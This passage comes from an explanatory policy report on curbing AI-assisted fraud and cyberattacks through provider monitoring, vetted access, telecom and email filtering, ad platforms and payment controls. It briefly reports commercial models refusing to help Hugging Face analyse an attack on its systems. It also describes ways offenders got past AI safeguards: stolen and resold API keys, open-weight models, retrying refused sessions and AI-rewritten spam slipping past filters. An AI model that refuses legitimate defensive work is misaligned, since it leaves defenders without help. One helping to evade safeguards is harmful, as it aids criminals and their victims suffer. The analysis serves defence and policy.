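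The companies' own reports on misuse give some idea of how late they usually act. In August 2025 Anthropic described an offender who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it, in some cases demanding more than $500,000. Another offender, who apparently couldn't write working malware without help, had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic banned both, but only after the first had stolen the data and the second had started selling the ransomware.

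In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring worked more like fast ex post enforcement than prevention. It still probably did better than a police investigation after the damage would have, because it interrupted the campaign and allowed Anthropic to warn the organisations concerned.

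These reports describe only the cases that the company detected, so they leave out offenders who were careful enough to escape notice. A rise in bans may mean that misuse is growing or that detection is improving. A provider could estimate how much it misses by having testers open accounts, behave like offenders and record how many of the accounts its monitoring catches.

The reports are also poor evidence of what a ban achieves, which depends on how hard the account is to replace. A ban could substantially hinder the ransomware seller if he depended on Claude and no other model was good enough. It would hardly hinder someone who can open a new account the same afternoon or switch to an open-weight model.

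Providers can make bans harder to get around by warning one another. After the ransomware case, Anthropic alerted its partners, and other providers can use such warnings to look for the same offender among their own customers. Sharing names is riskier than sharing technical evidence such as malware files or the addresses of servers used in an attack. In the invented example, 50 of the 131 people on the list are innocent even after the reviewer has checked every flag. If providers shared that list, those 50 people could lose access to every major AI service instead of a single account.

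### Vetted access for security work

Security professionals cause many of the false alarms about malware, because they study the same flaws and write some of the same code as attackers. A provider can verify who they are and relax the safeguards for them, which also improves the filter for everyone else. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 professionals and 50 offenders each ask a model to help break into a computer system, about 1 request in 21 comes from an offender. If the provider moves 900 of the professionals to a separate programme, offenders make 1 in 3 of the remaining requests, and the provider can refuse those requests with much less harm to honest users.

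OpenAI runs such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and OpenAI has since added more tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI listed these terms at the end of November 2026:

| Tier | Who can obtain it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with standard safeguards |
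| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised model |

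An individual applicant must be at least 18. OpenAI's instructions for individuals also require a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or pass it on to their customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands.

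The tiers differ greatly on the most dangerous work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests. The general model OpenAI built it on completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Blue made little difference because it removes only the separate filters, and the model itself still refuses. Blue may help much more with the defensive tasks OpenAI designed it for, which this test didn't measure.

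The share of approved members who misuse the programme would be a more important measure of it, because an offender who passes the vetting gains far more than one who opens an ordinary account. The stakes are also high for the general models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers can use Astra with standard safeguards, so those safeguards have to block the same capabilities that the vetting is meant to keep from offenders.

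Vetting also takes time. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff found that commercial models refused to analyse an attack on the company's systems. The staff would have been reasonable candidates for vetted access, but OpenAI reviews each application, and a company that applies during an attack may have to wait. Security teams should therefore apply before they need access. Small organisations and volunteers who maintain free software are the least likely to apply early, although many other people depend on their work.

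### Resellers and stolen credentials

Offenders can avoid all these checks by running a model on their own computers or using somebody else's account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found offenders doing both in the autumn of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September there was still no rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software fixes that companies were issuing. Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

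The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human help. Developers first made these frameworks for authorised security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. The damage ranged from outages to attackers taking full control of a victim's system.

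Neither Martin nor Johnson gives figures for how many attackers used each route, which makes it harder to decide how much to invest in account checks. Better checks can hinder resellers, but they don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model privately. Loui's comments suggest that the open route is already good enough for many attackers. He said that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that if the model refuses, an attacker can start a new session and try again. A provider could link those sessions to one account and notice the repeated attempts, but no provider monitors a model running on the attacker's own machine.

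Resale weakens identity checks because the reseller passes the check, or pays someone else to pass it, and the people using the account remain unknown. Their requests also arrive mixed together, so a pattern that would be obvious in one person's account is harder to see. However, closing a reseller's account cuts off all its users at once. Some may be honest people who wanted a lower price or live where the provider doesn't offer its service, but cutting them off probably does little harm compared with cutting off a service used mainly by legitimate customers.

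Stolen credentials create a different problem. Programs usually identify themselves to an API with a key, a long code that works like a password. If a thief copies a company's key, the provider sees a genuine customer with a verified identity, a good payment record and perhaps years of normal use. Closing the account would punish the victim. The provider has to look for changes in how the key is used, such as a sudden increase in volume, requests from an unfamiliar country or a new kind of content. The owner may also notice the thief's usage on its bill.

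Microsoft's lawsuit against one group shows how theft and resale can work together. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using paying customers' API keys to generate images that broke its rules. In December, it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen the keys, built software that used them while evading the safeguards, and sold access to others, who made material including sexual images of celebrities. The case didn't involve malware, but sellers of stolen access have little reason to care how buyers use it.

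The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A company can bring a civil case without waiting for the police, and the court can help it identify people and take control of their equipment. Damages are a less realistic aim, because the defendants are scattered across four jurisdictions and may have no assets that can be collected. Microsoft reported that the seizure led members of the group to blame one another, which suggests that it hurt them but doesn't show how many of their customers found another reseller.

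Providers can also make stolen keys less useful. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the customer has listed beforehand, so a thief who copies the key can't use it from any other address. Extending this rule to every customer would stop much of the trade in stolen keys, but it would inconvenience small developers whose addresses change often. A reasonable compromise would be to require it only for accounts with high spending limits or reduced safeguards, which are the most worth stealing.

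## Blocking delivery on platforms and telephone networks

An offender who runs an open-weight model at home or uses someone else's API key escapes the controls on models and accounts but still has to reach a victim. An email passes through the recipient's mail provider, a call through at least one telephone carrier, and an advertisement through the platform that shows it. Each of these companies can block delivery without knowing which model generated the text or voice.

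Ma and colleagues found scam campaigns by matching phone numbers, domains and addresses. The largest campaign included all 18 kinds of scam story in their classification. An AI provider would have had to recognise each kind separately, whereas blocking the shared numbers and domains would have hindered all of them, at least until the scammers bought new ones.

### Email and malware

Mail providers combine sender authentication, reputation and content filtering. For authentication, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and those servers add a digital signature to each message. The owner can also ask mail providers to reject any message that shows the domain in the sender's address but fails both tests. This makes it hard for a scammer to send email from a bank's real domain, but the scammer can still register a similar-looking domain for about a dollar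 and set it up to pass the tests.

Authentication is still useful against that scammer, because it ties each message to a domain whose behaviour the provider can record. If many recipients mark a domain's mail as spam, its reputation falls. A new domain has no reputation, so the provider may limit how much mail it accepts from it at first. The content filter then examines the words, links and attachments, and can be stricter with senders whose reputation is poor or not yet established. A request to pay an invoice may reach the inbox if it comes from a supplier with years of correspondence, but go to the spam folder if it comes from a domain registered yesterday.

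Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages a day would still have reached users. The true rate is probably somewhat lower than Google's figure, because nobody can count the unwanted messages that neither the filter nor the recipient recognised.

Even so, blocking on this scale makes delivery much more expensive. At the $80 per million messages that commercial spammers charged in 2008, a filter that stops 99.9% raises the price of each delivered message to 8 cents. That price would ruin someone advertising cheap pills, but a fraudster who takes $5,000 from one recipient in a thousand would spend only $80 per victim.

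AI may weaken content filters. In 2024, Malte Josten and Torben Weis had GPT-3.5 rewrite spam and tested the results on SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. It accepted up to 73.7% of the rewritten messages, compared with at most 0.4% when the researchers only replaced words using a dictionary. Rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message. The test suggests that relying on wording alone is risky, but it is less relevant to large mail providers, because better wording doesn't improve the reputation of the sending domain or the linked page.

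AI also lets a spammer send a million different messages instead of a million copies, so a provider can't stop them all by blocking copies of the first few that users report. It has to look for what the messages share, such as a link or a server. Providers can't easily establish whether AI-written messages reach real inboxes more often, because they would first have to know which ones AI wrote.

Malware that gets past the mail filter, or spreads without email, still has to get past the victim's computer. Prompt software updates and safe default settings help block it there, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Updates would have helped against the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, which used weaknesses that were already known. Safe defaults protect people who never change their settings. In 2022, for example, Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside Office documents)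 in files from the internet. Attackers switched to other file types, so defaults need regular revision too.

### How a telephone call gets its signature

Deborah Del Mastro's phone displayed a number with her own area code. Callers can falsify the number, which is known as spoofing, and the United States uses a system called STIR/SHAKEN to expose it. The regulator responsible is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how the system works:

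1. The carrier that puts the call onto an internet-based network creates a record containing its own name, the caller's number and an "attestation" of A, B or C. It signs the record digitally.
2. The record travels with the call through any other carriers on the route.
3. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

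The attestation indicates how much the signing carrier knows about the caller. A robocall is an automatically dialled or prerecorded call, and many are legitimate. The robocall figures below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from the company's carrier customers.

| Attestation | What the signing carrier asserts | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|
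| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | 7.8% |

A call with C-level attestation is nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as one with A-level attestation. But if a carrier blocked every C-level call, about 92% of the blocked calls would not be robocalls. The attestation level is therefore more useful as one piece of evidence among several than as a reason by itself to block a call.

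Many calls arrive with no attestation. Older telephone networks can't carry the attestation, so it is lost if any carrier on the route uses such a network. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that the seven largest American carriers signed about 85% of their inter-carrier traffic, and the others about 20%. Some of the loss may be deliberate. The FCC cites industry groups that contend scammers' calls are routed through older networks to remove their signatures.

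In TransNexus' data, 54.8% of calls reached the recipient's carrier with a signature in August 2026, compared with 38% in September 2025, although the mix of customers behind the two figures may differ. Because nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned, a carrier can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

Carriers also grade their own customers' calls, often inaccurately. According to TNS data cited by the FCC, some of the largest carriers gave an A attestation to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, and smaller carriers did so for 57%. Nobody can have a right to an invalid number, so all of these attestations were wrong. One carrier gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice because it had accepted the customer's general assurance about the numbers.

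Foreign calls should be easier to spot, since the American carrier that receives one from abroad is supposed to give it a C rating. But scammers can avoid this by setting up an American company that starts the call and, when the victim answers, connects them to somebody overseas. A consultant to the American Bankers Association found that this is why most illegal calls began inside the United States.

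Finally, even a correct A proves only that the caller is allowed to use the number, not that the caller is honest or the voice is real. Del Mastro's caller may have spoofed the local number or rented it lawfully. The FCC reported in March 2026 that most of its robocall investigations involved resold numbers. Some providers rotate through many of them, occasionally using a number only once, so that none collects enough complaints for a carrier to block it.

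### Removing carriers from the network

A few carriers seem to handle most illegal calls. ZipDX, a company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. Carriers may accept calls only from listed providers, so the FCC can cut a provider off from the American network by removing it from the database.

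The FCC (2025) removed 185 companies on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August. All 185 had appeared in at least one traceback, an investigation that follows a suspicious call back from carrier to carrier. The FCC removed the larger group for failing to keep their filings accurate, which is a weaker sign of involvement in fraud. Some of them may have carried few illegal calls.

US robocall volume fell after the removals, but by July 2026 it was back to about its level before them. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, reported in *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) that October's volume was 24% below the April peak of about 5 billion. Roughly half of that fall came before the first removal. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) gives YouMail's figure for July 2026 as 4.35 billion, little changed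 from July 2025, the last full month before the removals.

According to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), robocall volume in 2026 was roughly 13% lower than a year earlier, but this comparison is less suitable because the earlier period included the April peak. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years.

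The removals may still have prevented a larger rise. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, told AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, that enforcement "took out some of the big volume callers". The totals are also a poor measure of fraud because they include appointment and payment reminders. Only 49% of the robocalls in July 2026 were telemarketing or suspected scams. The totals also exclude calls dialled by hand, which Del Mastro's scammer may have used.

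A removed carrier is probably cheap to replace. Its owners can register another company, and its customers can move to a competitor that earns money from each additional call. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting scam calls from one provider after repeated tracebacks had identified it as a source.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers investigate any provider before accepting its calls. Carriers would have to ask for a real business address, former company names, the names of everyone who owns at least 10%, and any investigations or regulatory action in the past five years. A banned owner would need new people to act as a front as well as a new company name. This should do more than further removals to make banned providers hard to replace, provided that carriers check the answers.

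### Recognising an artificial voice

A carrier could try to stop cloned-voice fraud from any number by detecting artificial voices, but one difficulty is accuracy. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 fact checks that raised the possibility of AI involvement. The fact-checkers stated unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 cases, and wrote "almost certainly" or something similar in another 13. People may have made some of the remaining items without AI, so these may not all be failures of detection.

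The study covers online disinformation, mostly about politics. Telephone calls are probably harder to judge, because fact-checkers can replay a recording and look for its source, while a frightened parent hears only a few seconds of speech on a poor line. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that artificial audio is often hard to detect even in the online material they studied. Invisible watermarks help identify content from companies that add them, but an offender can choose a voice-cloning program that doesn't.

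Even a perfect detector of artificial voices would not be enough to identify scam calls, because many honest callers use such voices too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network carries a million artificial-voice calls a day from automated customer services and people who have lost their speech, and 1,000 from scammers with cloned voices. The detector would flag them all, and only one flagged call in 1,001 would be a fraud. Email has the same problem, since the sender of a well-written AI message may be an honest person writing in a second language. A detector is more useful for narrower checks, such as whether a caller who claims to be a particular relative is using a synthetic voice. A program on the recipient's phone could check this without sending the conversation to the carrier.

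### When the platform earns money from the advertisement

A company that sells advertising sees much more of a scam than a telephone carrier does. It has the advertisement, the linked page, the advertiser's payment details and users' complaints. But it also earns money each time it shows the advertisement, which gives it a reason not to look too closely.

In November 2025 Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. That is roughly an eighth of a cent per view.

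Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave "a selective view". He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and that the true figure was lower, but he declined to provide it. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements in 2025. The fall in reports is better evidence of progress than the number of removals, since a high number could also mean that scammers were submitting more advertisements. But reports would also fall if users stopped reporting scams.

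According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. A simple calculation shows what that threshold implies. If *p* is the probability that the advertiser is a scammer, a ban does more good than harm when:

*p* × harm from leaving a scammer > (1 − *p*) × loss from banning an honest advertiser

A 95% threshold for banning advertisers is right only if banning an honest advertiser costs 19 times as much as leaving a scammer. That ratio might be reasonable for Meta's own finances, but it is hard to defend once victims' losses count. If, to use invented numbers, a scammer would take $20,000 from users and a mistaken ban would cost an honest advertiser $5,000, the threshold should be 20%. Suspending doubtful advertisers until they prove their identity would be better still, because most honest ones could then return.

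Meta chose to charge suspects below the threshold higher prices. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and a likely scammer has to pay more than an honest advertiser to win. This removes scams with thin profits but leaves those that can afford the price. If Meta doubled the price of an advertisement that costs an eighth of a cent per view, a scammer would still pay only a quarter of a cent. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the penalty seems to have had some effect.

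The documents also indicate that in the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not to take actions costing more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A document from November 2024 put Meta's income from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, while the company expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. Fines of that size give a company little financial reason to stop, which is why some governments want platforms to bear part of the victims' losses.

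Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is the best evidence that the company could do more. A second Reuters article, from December 2025, reports that ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. A special team cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and resumed admitting new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The figures show that Meta could halve the share within months, but not how much money this saved victims.

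### Wrongly blocked messages, privacy and encryption

Blocking also affects honest people, who may not find out that their calls were blocked. Deaf people can make calls through a video relay service, in which an interpreter speaks to the other person for them. Convo, a relay company, told the FCC that its carrier intended to give these calls a C, and that other carriers might then block them or label them as spam. The FCC has asked whether carriers should have to give every relay call an A, which would protect deaf callers but might attract scammers to relay services.

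Filtering mistakes do less damage when the recipient can correct them. Mail providers put most doubtful messages in a spam folder, where the owner can find them. A carrier can send doubtful calls to voicemail and block only numbers that no honest caller could be using. Blocked callers also need a quick way to appeal, especially small businesses and clinics that call many people from one number.

Better checks on callers require carriers to hold more personal information, such as copies of company owners' identity documents. The FCC acknowledges that collecting and sharing such data could create new risks if the rules don't protect it. Scanning what people say or write is more intrusive still, and services such as WhatsApp can't do it because they encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. A program on the phone could examine messages before encryption, but it would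 have access to every user's private conversations.

The operator of an encrypted service can still see that a new account is contacting hundreds of strangers, and recipients can report messages. Reports are especially useful on encrypted services because they reveal a scam's content without anyone scanning the user's other messages, but they help only if the company acts on them. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were submitting about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

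## Cutting off payment

A scammer who gets past every filter still earns nothing until the victim's money arrives. Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods, which suggested that closing a few accounts could hurt spammers more than blocking millions of messages. Brand owners and card networks soon tried this, with some success. But most of the money scammers take now travels by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, which work quite differently from card payments.

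### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, a card network such as Visa, the merchant, and the acquiring bank that collects money for the merchant. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe the sequence:

1. The cardholder gives the card number to the merchant, who passes it to the acquiring bank along with the price.
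2. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank.
3. The issuing bank looks at the cardholder's funds, the size of the payment and the merchant's type of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside.
4. About a day later, the issuing bank transfers the money to the acquiring bank, which pays the merchant.

Cardholders can dispute a payment for many months afterwards. If the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank bears the loss, so it vets new merchants and charges risky ones more. An ordinary shop may pay less than 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk online seller may pay 10% or more. The bank also commonly withholds 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. This "holdback" covers refunds and fines, and a seller accused of a crime may lose all of it.

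Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pill shop sells $10,000 of pills a day and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. The bank then has $180,000 of the shop's money at any time. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, commented below an article by the news site Krebs on Security (2012) that pharmacy programmes' net revenue was 10–20% of sales. At 15%, the shop earns $1,500 a day, so losing the holdback wipes out 120 days of profit. Finding a new bank can take weeks, and if it took three, the shop would lose three more weeks of profit.

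### What happened after brand owners complained

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses that ran the shops behind the spam, for just over two years. Twenty-five sold medicines and 15 pirated software. They attempted 676 purchases with Visa cards, and 429 went through. They then used the card issuers' records to identify the merchant account that took each payment.

In November 2011 some brand owners began a campaign against these accounts. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the acquiring bank and threatened it with fines unless it acted. The researchers learned the dates of about 170 complaints, which gave them a natural experiment comparing accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had not. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

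The next question was whether the programme could still take payments. Whenever an account went out of use, McCoy and colleagues checked what happened to their next purchase from the same programme:

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
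| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The complaints clearly drove programmes away from their banks, and each forced move probably cost the programme a holdback, in many cases possibly more than $1 million. But hardly any more programmes stopped than would have without the complaints. At the 18% rate, about nine of the 48 accounts would have had no successor, and ten actually had none.

The two sectors also differed:

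| No further purchase succeeded | No complaint | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 18% (8 of 44) | 38% (6 of 16) |
| Pharmacies | 18% (26 of 141) | 13% (4 of 32) |

Six software accounts is only three more than expected at the 18% rate, which is too few to prove much. The sellers' messages are more convincing. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software).

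Brand owners could complain only about shops that sold their own products and had accepted a test purchase, so the targets weren't random and may have differed from other shops. Other events also interfered. Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had handled most of the software payments, was caught up in a banking crisis in the same month, and Visa had tightened its rules for online pharmacies in June. A failed purchase didn't always mean a programme had no bank, since some had learned to recognise the researchers and turn them away. The comparison also includes only accounts that went out of use, so it leaves out the few that survived a complaint.

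### Why persistence worked better against software

The software campaign covered every programme and pursued each new account as soon as it appeared. A bank that took on one of these sellers could therefore expect trouble within weeks, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept them.

Pharmacies were more numerous, sophisticated and profitable, and the complaints reached only some of them. One pharmacy programme, PharmCash, lost two accounts and opened two more at the same banks. After more complaints it lost those too, and opened accounts at two Chinese banks. A programme that makes enough money can treat such losses as a running cost.

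The pressure on pharmacies grew. A programme manager quoted by Krebs on Security said that from November 2011, Visa's fines were $25,000 for each domain selling brands such as Viagra. A shop that kept 15% of its sales would have to sell about $167,000 worth of pills to cover one fine. Savage later wrote that two pharmacy programmes in the study, CashAdmin and RxCashCow, had basically shut down.

Sellers adapted in several ways. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling other brands, so that company no longer had a right to complain. Fourteen pharmacy programmes at some point telephoned customers before accepting an order, and a few demanded a copy of an identity document. These checks kept out investigators but also customers, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders still went through.

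Pharmacies also disguised their sales. In 2010 close to 90% of their transactions carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Levchenko and colleagues had suggested that American banks refuse certain categories of purchase from the few banks that served spammers, but by then this rule would have missed most pharmacy sales. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) reports that by 2016 specialised payment firms were processing card payments for counterfeiters, filtering out test purchases and sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

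The method also needs somebody with a strong reason to complain. A software company loses sales to pirates and can afford to pursue them, but fraud victims rarely have anyone comparable to act for them. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* describes iWorks, an American company that charged customers for things they had never agreed to buy. Banks put iWorks and its related companies on Mastercard's list of problem merchants 29 times, and it paid about $5 million in fines in one year, but it kept its access to Visa and Mastercard. Visa's head of compliance testified that Visa had not expelled a merchant in at least 16 years, because a banned seller could change its name. The software campaign suggests that expulsion can work if someone also pursues the seller under its new name.

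### Why present scams are harder to cut off

AARP reports that people who complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, in 2025 had most often paid by credit card or payment app. They lost $737 million that way, but over $4 billion through bank transfers and cryptocurrency. The FTC had already found in 2024 that people lost more through these two methods than through all others combined. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) attributes over half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, or $11.4 billion, to cryptocurrency.

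Pill sellers who lost their card accounts tried other ways to get paid, including Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin. Savage wrote that their sales fell by an order of magnitude because American customers wouldn't pay in an unfamiliar way. He named ransomware as an exception, since frightened people will go to considerable trouble to pay. Voice fraud is similar. Deborah Del Mastro drove from shop to shop for hours to wire money to Mexico, and would probably have bought gift cards or cryptocurrency if the caller had told her to.

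The caller can therefore choose whichever payment method has the weakest controls. An FTC alert cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* lists wire transfers, gift cards, payment apps and cryptocurrency among the methods scammers usually demand. With a gift card, the scammer doesn't need a bank account, because the victim only has to read out the numbers.

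Merchant accounts were so costly to lose because an acquiring bank examined the business and could hold back part of its revenue. An authorised push payment goes straight to the recipient without an acquiring bank, so a mule who passes the money on quickly loses little when the account closes. The best opportunities to intervene are therefore before the transfer leaves the victim's bank and before the mule moves the money again.

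### Delaying transfers and checking names

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The government's policy note, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, explains that banks need the time to contact the customer or other people who may know about the payment.

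A payment delay works best against a scam that the victim can quickly discover. In a fake kidnapping, the victim only has to reach the supposed hostage to learn the truth. Investment scams last much longer. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a Frontier Economics study for Britain's payments regulator, cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. A three-day delay will help these victims only if bank staff can use it to change their minds.

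Delays inevitably affect many legitimate payments. In the year from October 2024, British losses to authorised push payment scams averaged £116 for every £1 million that people sent through Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. If a bank delayed the riskiest 1% of payments by value, and this caught 70% of the fraud, it would hold up £10,000 of every £1 million sent. About £81 of that £10,000 would be going to scammers, and the rest, more than 99%, would be legitimate.

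That may be acceptable for a short delay but would be a terrible basis for closing accounts. Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud* reports that banks must tell customers about a delay, explain how to release the payment, and compensate them for any interest or late fees.

Payee-name checks are faster. The bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they differ. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* dates the European requirement to 9 October 2025. According to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, the first month of checks by most French banks produced a full or partial match in 80% of 180 million transactions. Nearly all of the remaining transactions, up to 36 million, must have been harmless, for example because a company trades under another name,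 and people who see many warnings about harmless payments may stop reading them. The number of transfers hardly changed, which suggests that the checks caused little inconvenience but also that few people abandoned a payment because of them.

It is hard to say how much fraud these checks prevent. FinTech Global's *EU instant payment rules* repeats a claim by Tietoevry Banking, a technology supplier, that the checks helped cut fraud in the Netherlands by 81%. The supplier has an interest in selling such systems, and other controls may have contributed to the fall. Britain's largest banks introduced the check from 2020, too early for Frontier Economics to separate its effect from that of later measures. A caller can also get past the check by giving the victim the mule's real name and claiming, for example, that the account belongs to a lawyer.

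### Finding and freezing mule accounts

The receiving bank can look for signs that the victim's bank doesn't see. An account that has been quiet for months may receive money from several strangers and send it on within minutes. The bank can hold the incoming payment, freeze the account while it investigates, and trace any "second-generation" mules who received money from the first.

British banks have done much more of this since 2023, partly because a new rule made the receiving bank share the cost of reimbursing victims. Using data from 23 payment firms, Frontier Economics estimates that the value of push payment scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest reduction was 23%,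 and some made no reduction.

One would expect this pattern if better mule detection worked, since the worst firms had the most room to improve. Unusually high rates also tend to fall by themselves, but chance is unlikely to explain a reduction of more than half at all five firms. The size of the effect is less certain. Firms introduced warnings, payment holds and mule detection at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The estimate also includes only scams that victims reported within six months, which makes the figures comparable but leaves out many investment scams.

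Banks are much less successful at recovering money once it has arrived. In the first year, victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of eligible claims and at least some money in 28% of cases. Firms reported fewer measures against onward transfers than against the first payment, and attempts to require them to share data in real time have stalled. A mule can pass the money on within minutes, so the account will often be empty by the time the victim complains and the bank freezes it.

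Offenders can also have the money sent somewhere else. Reported losses from international push payments, which the British rule doesn't cover, were stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in these scams rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule.

### Using up the supply of mules

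A bank usually identifies a mule account only after a victim has paid into it. Scambaiters try to find it sooner by posing as victims and asking where to send the money. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an AI system that did this with real scammers for five months. Satyam and colleagues, who used its data, count more than 2,600 conversations. Scammers revealed payment details in about 32% of the conversations that had developed far enough, after an average of ten turns.

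Satyam and colleagues then modelled what would happen if scammers used AI as well. In their model, a scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and can't tell whether each new contact is a victim or a baiting agent. The scammer updates this belief after every reply, using Bayes' rule:

new belief in a real victim = *v* × *p* ÷ (*v* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*))

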